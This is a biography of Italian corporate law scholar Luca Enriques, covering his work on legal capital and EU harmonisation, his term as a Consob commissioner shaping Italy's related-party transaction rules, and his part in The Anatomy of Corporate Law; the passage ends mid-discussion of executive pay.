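# Luca Enriques: a professional biography

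## Who is Luca Enriques, and how did he become a corporate law scholar?

Luca Enriques is an Italian scholar of corporate law and financial regulation. He has been full professor of business law at Bocconi University in Milan since 2025. He writes in his Bocconi profile, *Luca Enriques*, that he was Professor of Corporate Law at Oxford from 2014 to early 2025 and is still a visiting research fellow there. From 2007 to 2012 he sat on the board of Consob, the Italian authority that supervises listed companies and securities markets.

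Corporate law governs how companies form, run and finance themselves, who controls them, and how managers, shareholders and creditors relate to one another. Much of it responds to the agency problem, the risk that someone acting for others will put their own interests first. A standard example is a manager who spends shareholders' money on an unprofitable takeover that flatters the manager's ego.

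The problem varies with who owns the company. In a large American or British company, thousands of investors may each hold a small fraction of the shares, and none of them gains enough from monitoring the managers to make it worthwhile. Italian listed companies more often have a controlling shareholder, typically a family, with enough votes to choose the board and direct the company. Enriques and Macey observed in *Creditors Versus Capital Formation* (2001) that managers in continental Europe are usually large shareholders themselves.

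A controlling shareholder can remove a bad manager, which is good for everybody. It can also enrich itself at the other shareholders' expense. If a shareholder with 30% of a company sells it a building worth €10 million for €15 million, the company loses €5 million. The seller bears €1.5 million of that loss through its shares but gains €5 million on the sale, so it ends up €3.5 million ahead. Lawyers call a deal between a company and someone with influence over it a related-party transaction. Many such deals are sensible, so banning them all would do harm.

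Pyramids increase the temptation. A family that owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of an operating company, controls the operating company but bears only about 26% of its losses. Enriques and Gatti (2006) wrote in *The Uneasy Case for Top-Down Corporate Law Harmonization in the European Union* that Italians tolerated this kind of private gain far more than the British did, and that lenient treatment of self-dealing was "acceptable in Italy and inconceivable in Britain".

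### Training and the Bologna years

Enriques studied law at the University of Bologna from 1988 to 1993 and graduated cum laude. His *Curriculum vitae* then lists a master's degree (LL.M.) at Harvard Law School in 1995–1996, on a Fulbright scholarship, and a doctorate in business law at Bocconi between 1995 and 1999. He worked on bank regulation before he taught it. From 1996 to 1999, during most of his doctorate, he was an officer in the regulatory affairs division of the Bank of Italy's banking supervision department.

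He joined the Bologna law faculty in 1999. Italian universities then had three permanent ranks: *ricercatore* (roughly a lecturer or assistant professor), *professore associato* (associate professor) and *professore ordinario* (full professor). Enriques held all three at Bologna. His CV lists him as lecturer from 1999 to 2001, associate professor from 2002 to 2004 and full professor from 2007 to 2012, with nothing for the years between 2004 and 2007. Jesus College, Oxford, his former college, instead lists him at Bologna continuously from 1999 to 2012. His 2006 article with Gatti calls him "Professor of Business Law" and Gatti an assistant professor, which suggests that Enriques was a full professor before 2007. Neither his CV nor his Oxford biographies explain the gap.

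He also worked outside academia in those years. He advised the Italian Treasury from 2000 to 2006, and again for two periods after 2014. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law, in *Luca Enriques*, describes the subject of this advice as corporate, banking and securities law, with a special focus on EU policy initiatives. From 2003 to 2007 he also consulted independently for the international law firm Cleary Gottlieb on company law, securities regulation, mergers and banking. In 2004 he reviewed *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*, a comparative work whose later editions he helped write.

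The clearest influence on his early writing came from two short stays at Cornell Law School, in 1999 and 2000. The school's programme in law and economics hosted the second stay. Scholars in this field judge legal rules by the incentives they create and the costs they impose. Jonathan Macey, his co-author on the 2001 article, was then a professor at Cornell.

### The case against legal capital

Legal capital is a fixed sum that shareholders commit to a company and may not take back while the company exists. It is linked to limited liability, under which the creditors of a failed company cannot claim the shareholders' own money. In the traditional European view, shareholders should leave a cushion for creditors in the business in return for this protection.

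Creditors do have something to fear from shareholders, as an example from Enriques and Macey shows. A company owes its bank $80 and must choose between two investments. The first returns a certain $100. The second returns either $50 or $150, with equal odds, so its average return is also $100. Under the safe choice, the bank gets its $80 and the shareholders keep $20. Under the gamble, the bank gets $50 or $80, an average of $65, while the shareholders get nothing or $70, an average of $35. The gamble creates no wealth on average, but it moves an average of $15 from the bank to the shareholders, who make the choice. Shareholders can also pay themselves large dividends and leave the company without the assets to repay its creditors.

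The EU's answer was the Second Company Law Directive of 1976, which applied to public limited companies. Its main requirements were these:

- A company needed capital of at least €25,000 before it could start business. Member states could ask for more, and Italy asked for €100,000.
- Shareholders who paid in assets rather than cash needed an independent expert's valuation. A promise of future work did not count as payment.
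- A company could not pay a dividend if its net assets would then fall below its subscribed capital plus the reserves it had to keep.
- It could buy back its own shares only with the shareholders' approval, and could hold no more than 10% of its capital in this way.
- It could not lend money or give security to help someone buy its shares.
- If it wanted to reduce its capital and pay out the difference, existing creditors could demand security first.

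Some countries, including Italy and France, went further and required companies that had lost too much of their capital to raise more, convert into a type of company with a lower capital requirement, or wind up.

Enriques and Macey thought that almost none of this helped creditors. The minimum capital was trivial and bore no relation to a company's debts or the dangers of its business. A heavily indebted carrier of radioactive waste needed no more capital than a debt-free software designer. A company could also lose its initial capital in its first months of trading, so a sensible lender ignored that figure and looked at the company's current finances.

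Lenders also have better tools, since a bank can charge more interest, take collateral, or write dividend limits tailored to the borrower into the loan contract. The usual reply is that employees, small suppliers and accident victims cannot do any of this. Enriques and Macey answered that weak creditors benefit from the limits that banks negotiate, because a company that stays solvent can pay all its creditors.

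Their more ambitious argument was that if the protection were worth its cost, companies would offer it without any law. They imagined a small supplier that sells €200 million of components a year to a single dominant customer. If capital protection is worth €10 million a year to the supplier and costs the customer €5 million, the customer can offer it in return for a discount, and any price between €190 million and €195 million leaves both better off. If the protection costs more than it is worth, nobody should want it. This argument assumes that the supplier can work out what the protection is worth. Enriques and Macey admitted that the paternalist objection on this point was "difficult to dismiss", and doubted only that legal capital was the cheapest form of paternalism. The model fits accident victims worst, because they never bargain.

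They listed the rules' drawbacks as expert reports, legal fees and delay, along with some that were less visible. A start-up with little cash could not pay its lawyers or engineers in shares for future work. The dividend test relied on historical book values, so a company whose value lay in ideas might be unable to return money it had no good use for. The ban on financial assistance cast doubt on buy-outs that used the target's assets as security. A company with market power could also pass these costs on to the weakest people it dealt with, whom the rules were meant to protect.

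Enriques and Macey attributed the rules' survival to the groups that gained from them. Managers had an excuse to keep profits inside the company, accountants sold valuations, lawyers sold guidance, established firms faced fewer new rivals, and banks faced weaker competition from stock markets. Enriques and Macey wanted the EU to repeal the directive and borrow from the American Model Business Corporation Act, which lets a company pay out money if its assets still cover its liabilities and it can still pay its debts as they fall due. In cases of abuse, courts could hold the shareholders of closely held companies personally liable.

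The article relies almost entirely on reasoning about incentives and on worked examples. It opens by claiming that legal capital helps to explain why American stock markets were so much stronger than European ones. That claim needs much more evidence than the article offers, because the two economies differed in many other ways.

The German legal scholar Wolfgang Schön was among those who still defended the old system. In *The Future of Legal Capital* (2004), he agreed that a minimum capital requirement does little for creditors, though he thought it no great burden on a serious entrepreneur either. He defended the limits on dividends as the most efficient way to stop a company from paying out too much before it fails, arguing that they leave less room for manipulation than the solvency tests of English and American law.

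The two sides disagree about whether a balance-sheet test restrains dividends better than a solvency test. A solvency test relies on directors' predictions of whether the company will be able to pay its debts, and an optimistic director may overestimate that ability, whereas a balance sheet records past events. But Enriques and Macey held that managers can use accounting choices to set the profit figure almost as they like. They also argued that a controlling shareholder who wants money out will take it through a salary or a related-party transaction, which no dividend rule catches. The second argument seems stronger, particularly for Italy, but it also counts against the American test they preferred.

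The argument went on for years. Miola (2005), in *Legal Capital and Limited Liability Companies*, reported that resistance to abolition was still strong because nobody had proved that the European rules protected creditors less efficiently. That year Enriques published a reply in Italian to one of his critics, Francesco Denozza, listed in the University of Bologna's publication list, *Enriques, Luca*. The EU amended the directive in 2006 but kept it in force.

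### Doubts about harmonisation

In a footnote to the 2001 article, Enriques and Macey had set aside the larger question of whether the EU should harmonise company law at all, that is, use legislation to make its member states' laws more alike. Enriques took up that question in *Company Law Harmonization Reconsidered*. He wrote that lawyers tend to treat harmonisation as an ideal that can only make things better, but that the answer changes once one looks at its actual record. He developed this into a general argument with Matteo Gatti, then at the University of Milan-Bicocca. By 2006 the EU had more than fifty directives and regulations touching on company and securities law, and the European Commission was planning more.

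Enriques and Gatti went through the usual justifications. The most popular was the fear of a "race to the bottom". American companies may choose which state's law governs them, and a large share choose Delaware. Critics say that Delaware wins by pleasing managers, who make the choice, at the expense of shareholders. Enriques and Gatti thought a European country was unlikely to do the same. Taxes and legal obstacles still made it hard for an existing company to move, and a government that wanted the business would have to spend heavily at once for a small and distant reward. Some German entrepreneurs were already setting up English companies to avoid minimum capital rules at home, but according to the 2001 argument, those rules had protected hardly anyone.

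Enriques and Gatti set three conditions for the EU to step in: there must be a real market failure, the member states must be unable or unwilling to correct it, and the common rule must do more good than harm. They doubted that the third would often hold. The lobbies that block reform in national capitals also have offices in Brussels, and officials there answer less directly to voters.

They had more sympathy for the aim of a single market. A law that stops an Italian company from merging with a French one is a barrier, and the EU is the right body to remove it. But governments rarely agreed to drop a barrier without adding common rules in exchange. The 2005 directive on cross-border mergers, for instance, came with pre-merger certificates, required majorities and a complicated procedure for employee participation. Legislators could create a "level playing field" by levelling up or down,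 and the phrase doesn't specify which.

Enriques and Gatti weighed these small benefits against the drawbacks of harmonisation. It replaced twenty-five competing lawmakers with one, which left less room for experiment. A single rule had to fit countries with very different owners, markets and attitudes to self-dealing. Mistakes were also hard to undo. Experts had proposed simplifying the Second Directive in 1999, but the amendments arrived seven years later. Enriques and Gatti made an exception for areas such as accounting conventions, where having a common standard matters more than its content. Otherwise they endorsed another scholar's advice that the Commission should have "the courage to do next to nothing".

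The argument is hardest to defend on controlling shareholders, because if they can block reform in Rome, an outside lawmaker would seem to be minority shareholders' best hope. Enriques and Gatti knew that national politicians sometimes use Brussels to push through what they cannot pass at home, but they doubted that any existing company law measure was an example. They also thought EU rules against self-dealing would fail, because vague standards would let local judges remain lenient and precise rules would catch good deals along with bad ones. In their view, Italy needed better enforcement of laws against self-dealing, which depended on courts and a business culture that no directive could supply.

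They saw some merit in an optional European regime that companies could choose in place of national law, but warned that governments tend to weaken such proposals. The Commission has now proposed such a regime, "EU Inc", which would give start-ups one company form across the Union. National governments adopted their negotiating position on it on 23 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Enriques, Nigro and Tröger (2026) complained in *Brussels should withdraw EU Inc before it goes off* that the governments had cut the insolvency chapter and left national law to fill the many gaps. They urged the Commission to withdraw the text.

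## What did he do as a Consob commissioner?

Consob (Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa) dates from the 1970s. It writes detailed rules where the law authorizes it to, requires companies and their large shareholders to give it information and to publish that information, and fines those who break the rules. At full strength it has a president and four other commissioners, all appointed by decree of the President of the Republic on the government's nomination. They decide collectively. For instance, the staff may investigate a company and propose a fine, but only the commissioners can impose it.

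The decree appointing Enriques dates from 28 May 2007, according to Consob's list of past members, the *Storico della composizione della Commissione Nazionale per le Societa' e la Borsa*. He replaced Carla Rabitti Bedogni, another professor, on 15 June. A later law extended his five-year term to seven years, but he resigned with effect from 16 June 2012, the day after the original term would have ended. The resignation notice, carried by the news site Blitz Quotidiano, gave purely personal reasons and mentioned that the original end date was close. He returned to his chair at Bologna, from which he had been on leave, starting with a sabbatical at Harvard.

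From July to December 2010, Consob had only three members instead of five: Vittorio Conti as acting president, Michele Pezzinga and Enriques. One commissioner had left in April, the president's term had ended on 30 June, and their replacements arrived only in January 2011. For most of his term, though, Enriques was one of five members, and the commission made its decisions collectively.

### The 2008 speech

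Enriques explained how he saw the supervisor's job in *A dieci anni dal Testo Unico della Finanza*, a speech at Rome's Tor Vergata university on 29 October 2008. He spoke in a personal capacity, with a notice that his opinions did not bind Consob. The speech marked the tenth anniversary of the Testo Unico della Finanza, the act that governs Italian securities markets, but attention at the time was on the financial crisis.

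His main theme was accountability. As company lawyers and superheroes know, Enriques remarked, great power brings great responsibility. The original act had given Consob wide powers to write rules but only small fines to enforce them. In 2005, after the dairy group Parmalat collapsed in a huge fraud, parliament strengthened Consob's powers of investigation and raised the fines sharply. Consob was now central to Italian company law, but its organisation had hardly changed since its founding statute.

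He described two ways of keeping a supervisor to its purpose. The US Congress held the Securities and Exchange Commission on a short leash through its annual budget and frequent hearings. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied more on its internal structure. Independent non-executives held a majority on its board, and it had to give written reasons whenever it rejected the views of its consumer and practitioner panels. Enriques did not choose between them, and asked only that Italian reformers think about which features would work in Italy. (Britain abolished the FSA in 2013, so that example has not aged well.)

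He also expected a wave of new regulation and worried that it would be careless. Rules have costs and people try to get round them, he argued, and the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act had shown the harm that hasty rules could do. He compared banning stock options because they had encouraged bankers to gamble to banning mobile phones because criminals find them useful. Independent directors had failed to restrain the managers of the world's largest banks, but he thought they might still manage the more modest job of watching for conflicts of interest, which Consob was proposing to give them.

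In the speech, Enriques supported making the "passivity rule" optional. Under this rule, the managers of a target company may not obstruct a takeover bid unless the shareholders agree. The rule is meant to make managers perform well by exposing them to the threat of a takeover. Enriques wanted it to be optional because he thought the attempt to open up Italian companies by decree had failed. Outside regulated industries, he saw no company that was seriously open to a hostile bid. Parmalat, which had re-emerged from insolvency with dispersed shareholders, came closest, but its pending lawsuits deterred bidders.

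He reasoned that a controlling shareholder who enjoys large private gains from control will not risk losing them for nothing. If the law takes away the company's defences, a controlling shareholder who needs outside money will keep control through a pyramid or a shareholders' pact instead of selling down their stake. He called closed ownership a symptom and large private gains the disease. He thought policymakers should target those gains, and that related-party transactions were the obvious place to start.

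### The rules on related-party transactions

The Parmalat and Cirio scandals had made the problem hard to ignore. Both were food companies. Cirio's controlling shareholder also owned the Rome football club Lazio, while the family behind Parmalat controlled football clubs in Italy, Brazil and Chile and invested in tourism, broadcasting and art auctions. *Regulation and self-regulation of related party transactions in Italy* (Bianchi, Ciavarella et al., 2014), which Enriques co-wrote, describes how assets moved from the listed companies to these side businesses, partly through related-party transactions.

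Italian law did little to stop this. Since 2003 a director with a personal interest in a deal had only to disclose that interest and could then vote on the deal. In December 2004 the government added an article to the Civil Code that required listed companies to adopt fair and transparent procedures for such deals, following principles that Consob would set, but it gave no deadline. Consob began work in early 2007, before Enriques arrived, and published a proposal in April 2008.

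That proposal, Consob's *Disciplina regolamentare di attuazione dell'art. 2391-bis del codice civile* (2008), compared three approaches: making the existing voluntary code of good practice binding, giving independent directors the central role, or requiring a shareholder vote on every large deal, as Britain did. Consob scored each one from −3 to +3 on its costs and benefits for investors, companies, the regulator and the wider public. The independent-director approach scored highest, but the overall differences were small and Consob conceded that the scores involved a good deal of discretion, so they can't have settled much. The main argument against compulsory votes was that calling a shareholders' meeting takes time and money, which might put companies off good deals as well as bad ones.

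Consob adopted Regulation 17221 on 12 March 2010, and the rules came into force the following January. They sort deals by size, and a deal is "of greater importance" if any of three ratios exceeds 5%. The main ratio divides the value of the deal by the company's market value or book equity, whichever is larger (banks use regulatory capital). The other two compare assets and liabilities. If the company's parent is also listed, the threshold for deals with the parent is 2.5%.

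The company must publish a document on each large deal within seven days of approving it. The document names the related party, explains why the deal suits the company and how the parties set the price, and states how each director voted. The company must also report large deals in its half-yearly and annual accounts.

The approval procedure also depends on size:

- For a smaller deal, a committee with a majority of independent directors gives an opinion. The company may go ahead against its advice, but must then publish the reasons after the end of the quarter.
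- For a large deal, a committee made up entirely of independent directors with no tie to the other party follows the negotiations and can comment on them. The board needs its approval.
- In both cases the committee can hire its own experts at the company's expense.

In the summary *Italian Regulator Issues New Rules on Related-Party Transactions*, Greene (2010), a partner at Cleary Gottlieb, called the independent directors' role "pivotal".

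Their veto is only a default, however, and a company's procedures may let the board put a vetoed deal to a shareholder vote. The deal then fails if most of the votes cast by unrelated shareholders go against it. But the company may also decide that these votes can block the deal only if the unrelated shareholders at the meeting hold a minimum share of the capital, which can be up to 10%.

Suppose again that a shareholder with 30% of a company sells it a building worth €10 million for €15 million. The company has a market value of €240 million, book equity of €200 million and total assets of €600 million. The main ratio is 15/240, or 6.25%, so the deal counts as large, even though the price is only 2.5% of the company's assets. At a price of €10 million, the ratio would be 4.2% and the lighter procedure would apply. The independent directors hire a valuer, learn that the building is overpriced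 by €5 million and reject the deal.

If the company has kept the default rule, the deal cannot go ahead. Suppose instead that it allows an override, with the 10% minimum. At the meeting, the seller votes its 30% in favour. Other shareholders with 8% of the capital attend and all vote against. Because they fall short of 10%, they cannot block the deal, and it passes by 30 to 8. If other shareholders with 12% had attended and 7% had voted no, the deal would have failed, even with 35% voting yes. Small shareholders seldom attend meetings, so the minimum can decide the outcome.

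In 2006 Enriques and Gatti doubted that EU rules against self-dealing would work, whether vague or precise. The Consob regulation avoids part of this dilemma. It specifies which deals need scrutiny and lets people inside the company judge their merits, which helps only if those people are willing to reject a deal.

Consob has revised the rules several times. Under its *Regulations containing provisions relating to transactions with related parties* (2021), the English text in force from July 2021, listed-company directors with a conflicting interest in a deal must now abstain from the board's vote on it. In March 2026 Consob opened a consultation on further changes with *Proposte di modifica dei regolamenti in materia di emittenti, mercati e operazioni* (2026).

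### What companies and investors objected to

Consob received more than thirty responses to the 2008 proposal. According to Enriques's speech, nobody objected in principle to prompt and detailed disclosure of large deals. Respondents disagreed mostly about who should approve such deals.

A companies' association set out the business case in *Osservazioni al documento di consultazione in materia di "Disciplina Regolamentare"* (2008). It accepted that independent directors should have an important part in examining a deal, but not a veto, and warned that directors with such a heavy role would expect higher pay. It also disliked the idea of excluding related shareholders from a vote, since that would take the decision away from those with the most money in the company. Its more technical complaints had some success, as a comparison with the final rules shows:

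| Subject | 2008 proposal | Association's objection | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 5%, but 1% for deals with the controlling party in some companies, such as those with a listed parent | Too rigid | 5%, or 2.5% for deals with a listed parent |
| Negotiations | Independent directors have a "decisive role" in conducting them | Often not even executive directors take part at this stage | Independent directors receive information and may comment |
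| Publication | Full document without delay | Essential facts at once, full document within 15 days | Full document within seven days |
| Experts' opinions | Published | Rivals would learn secrets, and advisers would write less for fear of being sued | Company may publish only the key elements |
| Adding deals together | All deals with the same party over a rolling 12 months | Sweeps in unrelated deals and is costly to track | Only similar deals, or parts of one plan, within the year |

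Institutional investors and some academics, by contrast, wanted stricter rules, with a larger role for the shareholders' meeting, on the British model, or for directors elected by minority shareholders. Every institutional investor that responded also opposed letting large, newly listed companies use the lighter procedure. Consob kept the exemption for newly listed companies, except those controlled by another listed company, and the shareholders' meeting became mainly a way to bypass the independent directors. These choices were consistent with Enriques's statement in his speech that the commission was sensitive to companies' worries. But Consob kept the veto as the default, which was the most important point.

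The override caused one more argument. In June 2010 Consob consulted on draft guidance that would let a board introduce the vote without amending the company's charter. In *Osservazioni al documento di consultazione del 23 giugno 2010*, Azzarà and Di Marino (2010) objected that shareholders vote on charter amendments but not on internal procedures, so the minority would have no say in a mechanism meant to protect it. Consob issued the final guidance, *Indicazioni e orientamenti per l'applicazione del Regolamento sulle operazioni con parti correlate* (2010), that September, with the three remaining commissioners in office.

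### How companies used their freedom

The 2014 study looked at how companies used these options. It was not an outside evaluation, since Enriques had helped adopt the rules and his four co-authors worked at Consob. Bianchi and colleagues read the internal procedures of 125 companies, which were all those subject to the full rules at the end of 2010 except companies with a two-tier board. These 125 companies made up 88% of the Italian stock market by value.

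They scored each company's strictness from 0 to 5. A company could earn up to 1.5 points for setting a size threshold below 5%. It could earn up to one point each for a narrow exemption for small deals, for keeping the veto or allowing an override with no minimum attendance, and for not letting urgent deals skip the procedure. It earned another half point if it didn't cap the independent directors' budget for outside advice.

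The average score was 2.11. Only eight companies lowered the size threshold. Eighty-two adopted the override, and 60 set the minimum at the full 10%, so almost half the sample chose the weakest version that Consob allowed. The strictest company, with a score of 4.67, was a large financial firm without a controlling shareholder. The least strict, with 0.33, was a fairly small property company with a dominant shareholder, and it limited its independent directors to €15,000 of outside advice per deal.

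Bianchi and colleagues then used regressions, adjusted for size and industry, to see which companies wrote strict procedures. Companies without a controlling shareholder scored higher on average (2.69 against 2.02), though the difference was less certain after the adjustments. The clearest result was that companies whose controlling shareholder held less than half the shares and used no pyramid or special share classes scored about half a point lower than the rest. This fits the theory, because such an owner has control but bears less than half of any loss. Companies with pyramids or special share classes scored slightly above average, although by the same reasoning they should have been laxer still. Bianchi and colleagues suggested that these companies were worried about their reputation.

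The share of independent directors on the board made no measurable difference. Having at least one director nominated by institutional investors did seem to matter, and was associated with a score about 0.55 points higher. Bianchi and colleagues attributed this to who decides on reappointment. An independent director who annoys the controlling shareholder may lose the seat, while a director chosen by investors is more likely to lose it by being too lenient. The result raises doubts about the regulation's heavy reliance on independent directors in general, and suggests that the investors who asked for a bigger role for minority directors in 2008 had good reason to do so.

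The evidence for it is thin, though. Only 14 companies had such a director, the result just missed the usual 5% level of significance, and institutional investors may find it easier to get a director elected at companies that are already well run. The score also measures written procedures rather than behaviour. Bianchi and colleagues checked for window-dressing by counting the large deals that companies had exempted as routine. They found no general pattern, but one state-controlled company with a high score of 3.50 had exempted 16 deals.

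### Enforcing the rules

Enriques had warned in 2008 that enforcement of the regime would be weak at first, because minority shareholders had no practical way to sue and Consob's powers were indirect. In *Enforcing Rules on Related Party Transactions in Italy*, Bianchi, Enriques and Milič (2018) explain that Consob could fine a company for poor disclosure, but could not fine the directors who approved an unfair deal or the shareholder who profited from it. For breaches of the approval procedure, it could fine only the members of the board of auditors, a separate body that monitors the directors in most Italian companies.

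Disclosure increased. Companies published about 25 documents a year on related-party transactions under the old rules, which covered only unusual deals, and about 65 a year from 2011 to 2016. Reported deals with controlling shareholders or directors rose from fewer than ten a year to about 60. Investors could now see these deals, though the deals themselves did not necessarily become more common.

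The first big test again involved Parmalat. In 2011 the French dairy group Lactalis bought 83% of it despite the lawsuits. Parmalat had more than €1 billion in cash, and within months it agreed to place all of it with a company in the heavily indebted Lactalis group at about 3% interest. Consob could not simply forbid this, so it used its power to demand information and made Parmalat tell investors how much Lactalis owed and what else Parmalat might have done with the money.

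In May 2012, weeks before Enriques left, Parmalat agreed to spend about €900 million of its cash on Lactalis's American business. Mediobanca, the bank advising Parmalat's independent directors on the price, had lent Lactalis about €400 million. Consob inspected Parmalat's offices and found that Lactalis had helped to choose the bank and had pressed it to justify a high price. A court-appointed administrator later concluded that the price was about $150 million too high, and in 2013 the two companies agreed to cut it by $130 million. Consob also fined the auditors. An activist fund with a minority stake, the public prosecutor and the court also contributed to this result, but Consob supplied much of the evidence.

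Bianchi, Enriques and Milič add that enforcement later declined. Consob's information requests and sanctions peaked in 2013. Its corporate governance division shrank from 51 people to 41 within five years, and its plan for 2016–2018 did not mention related-party transactions. They suggest that the commissioners, all of them lawyers after 2013, were more cautious about informal pressure, and that the public had forgotten the scandals, though they admit that this is speculation. They are not neutral, since Enriques was a commissioner until 2012 and Bianchi ran the unit that enforced the rules until 2014. The figures on staff and sanctions support their account, but others might give more weight to the complaint by some Italian legal scholars at the time that Consob had exceeded its powers by pressing independent directors on whether a deal was in the company's interest at all.

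## What is The Anatomy of Corporate Law, and what was his part in it?

*The Anatomy of Corporate Law* (2004), by Kraakman, Davies and colleagues, explains company law in Europe, the United States and Japan as a set of answers to the same few problems. Enriques was not among the seven scholars who wrote it, three of whom worked in the United States and the others in England, Germany, Switzerland and Japan.

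In *The Comparative Anatomy of Corporate Law* (Enriques 2004), his review that year for the *American Journal of Comparative Law*, he called the book the first comparative and functional analysis of the subject that was both global and comprehensive. He reported that it had taken nine years, during which the whole group met about half a dozen times. He described Reinier Kraakman of Harvard as the group's recognised intellectual leader and praised Kraakman's earlier work, much of it with Henry Hansmann of Yale, as path-breaking.

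The second edition of *The Anatomy of Corporate Law* (Kraakman, Armour and colleagues, 2009) added two authors, Enriques and John Armour, both of whom had reviewed the first. The third edition (Kraakman, Armour and colleagues, 2017) has eleven authors, of whom Mariana Pargendler and Wolf-Georg Ringe are new. A fourth does not seem to have appeared, and Enriques lists none in his 2025 CV.

Each chapter has its own authors. Enriques co-wrote four of the ten in 2009 and five in 2017:

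| Chapter | His co-authors in 2009 | His co-authors in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Governance and shareholders as a class | Hansmann, Kraakman | Armour, Hansmann, Kraakman |
| 4. Governance, minority shareholders and other groups | Hansmann, Kraakman | Hansmann, Kraakman, Pargendler |
| 6. Related-party transactions | Hertig, Kanda | Hertig, Kanda, Pargendler |
| 9. Securities markets | (not his chapter) | Hertig, Kraakman, Rock |
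| 10. Beyond the Anatomy | Davies, Hertig, Hopt, Kraakman | Armour, Pargendler, Ringe |

Enriques has never been credited on the two chapters that set out the framework. Hansmann and Kraakman wrote the original opening chapter, *What is Corporate Law?* (2004), so the approach predates his involvement. He helped apply it, mostly to subjects he already worked on. The 2009 chapter on related-party transactions came out while he was a Consob commissioner, between the regulator's first proposal on such deals and its final regulation.

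### Comparing laws by the problems they solve

A lawyer who compares countries by doctrine would find no British equivalent of the German supervisory board. A large German company has two boards, one that manages the business and another that appoints and monitors the managers, while a British company has a single board for both jobs. But British boards hand much of the monitoring to committees of independent directors. Armour, Enriques and colleagues (2017), in *The Basic Governance Structure of Public Corporations*, observe that this brings the two systems closer than they look. The German separation can also be weaker in practice, since managers of companies without a controlling shareholder can often pick their own supervisors.

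This approach, called the functional method, starts from a practical problem, such as who will monitor the managers, and compares how legal systems deal with it. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017) justify the method in *Foundations of Corporate Law* by pointing out that businesses face roughly similar problems in every market economy. They concede that "functional" has a bad reputation, particularly in sociology, and that "economic" might be more accurate. But many scholars distrust that word too, because lawyers have so often used economics to argue for laissez-faire.

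They find five features in business corporations everywhere:

- **Legal personality:** the company can own property and make contracts in its own name.
- **Limited liability:** shareholders risk only what they invested.
- **Transferable shares:** an investor can sell out without disturbing the business.
- **Delegated management:** a board, rather than the shareholders, has charge of the business.
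- **Investor ownership:** the people who supply the equity capital hold the ultimate control and receive the profits.

These features make it easier to raise money from strangers, but also shape the conflicts that follow. Limited liability exposes creditors to more risk than they would face with a partnership. Transferable shares make stock markets possible, so ownership can spread among people who know little about what the managers are doing.

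The book's examples come mainly from Brazil, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Armour and colleagues admit they chose the legal systems they knew best.

### Three agency problems and ten strategies

In *Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement*, Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman (2009) apply the idea of an agency problem to any relationship in which one party, the principal, depends on what another, the agent, does. The agent usually knows more than the principal and can exploit that advantage. They identify three such conflicts in companies. The first two, which had already appeared in Enriques's early work, are between managers and shareholders and between controlling and minority shareholders, although a minority that can veto decisions may also abuse its position. The third is between the company and the outsiders it deals with, such as creditors,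 workers and customers, whom it may exploit.

A law that restrains agents can also help them. For example, creditors will lend to a company more cheaply if they trust it not to strip out its assets. Enriques and Macey had used much the same logic in their case against legal capital.

Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman then list ten legal strategies for reducing these conflicts:

| Strategy | How it protects the principal | Example |
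|---|---|---|
| Rules | Require or forbid specific acts in advance | Limits on dividends |
| Standards | Set a general duty, which a court applies afterwards | A duty to act in good faith |
| Entry | Sets conditions for dealing with the principal in the first place | Disclosure before a share sale |
| Exit | Lets the principal leave | The right to sell shares |
| Selection | Lets the principal choose the agent | Election of directors |
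| Removal | Lets the principal dismiss the agent | A vote to remove a director |
| Initiation | Lets the principal propose a decision | Shareholders proposing a merger |
| Veto | Lets the principal approve or block a decision | A shareholder vote on the board's merger plan |
| Trusteeship | Gives the decision to someone with no strong financial stake in it | Approval by independent directors |
| Reward | Pays the agent for serving the principal | Share options for managers |

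They call the first four "regulatory" strategies and the other six "governance" strategies. Regulatory strategies depend on a court or regulator that can find out what happened and punish wrongdoing. Governance strategies leave more to the principals, who need to be well informed and able to act together. A thousand small shareholders, for example, may never use their right to dismiss the board. Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman offer the list as an aid to thinking and admit that the categories overlap. The Italian regulation on related-party transactions, for instance, combines disclosure, trusteeship and a possible shareholder vote.

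The list helps explain some national differences. Where controlling shareholders are common, the law tends to give shareholders strong rights to appoint directors and make decisions, because controlling shareholders are able to use them. In the United States, most shareholders were scattered and passive for much of the twentieth century, so they relied more on independent directors and on pay linked to the share price.

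Large investment funds have since gathered many of those scattered shares, which creates another agency problem, between fund managers and their clients. Suppose five rival funds each own 4% of a company, and one spends $1 million on research that raises the company's value by $100 million. Each fund's stake gains $4 million, but only one fund has paid for the research. Clients judge a fund largely against its rivals, so that fund looks worse than the other four. Armour and colleagues point out that activist hedge funds, which earn their fees on absolute returns, therefore often take the lead. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether this benefits society.

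They were also cautious about independent directors. A director with no ties to a company usually knows less about it, and many people blamed ill-informed boards for some of the bank failures of 2008 and 2009. It is hard to tell whether independent directors improve a company's results, because a company may appoint more of them in response to bad results. Armour and colleagues also questioned whether a director appointed by the controlling shareholder will defend minority shareholders, a doubt the Italian evidence had already raised.

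### Executive pay as an example

Pay can reduce the conflict between managers and shareholders or make it worse. Take again the manager tempted by a flattering takeover, and suppose it will cost the company $100 million. A manager on a fixed salary loses nothing directly, but one who owns 1% of the shares loses $1 million, which might be enough to deter them. However, managers influence the boards that set their pay, and may use that influence to get a large grant of shares for ordinary work. Share prices can also be a poor guide to performance, especially in innovative companies that investors struggle to understand.

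Several other strategies can keep the reward in check:

- **Rules:** since 2002, American law has banned company loans that help senior executives exercise their options.
- **Standards:** German company law requires managers' pay to be reasonable.
- **Disclosure:** companies publish what they pay, so investors can object or sell.
- **Trusteeship:** a committee of independent directors sets the pay.
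- **Shareholder votes:** investors vote on the pay, though in the United States this "say on pay" vote is only advisory.

The United States has relied most heavily on rewards, with disclosure as the traditional safeguard. A 1994 tax change unintentionally gave share options a large boost, because companies could no longer deduct more than $1 million a year of an executive's pay unless the pay depended on performance. In 2010, Congress added the advisory vote and required pay committees to consist entirely of independent directors.

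Germany has used performance pay less and given courts more power over the board's decisions. Controlling shareholders are also more common there, and they can restrain pay directly. Armour and colleagues compare the two countries using two lawsuits from the same period.

In the American case, Disney paid its departing president $140 million under a termination clause in his contract. Shareholders sued Michael Eisner, the chief executive, and the other directors. There was evidence of negligence, and the president had been a close friend of Eisner's. The Delaware courts still cleared the directors under the business judgment rule, which protects decisions that directors make in good faith.

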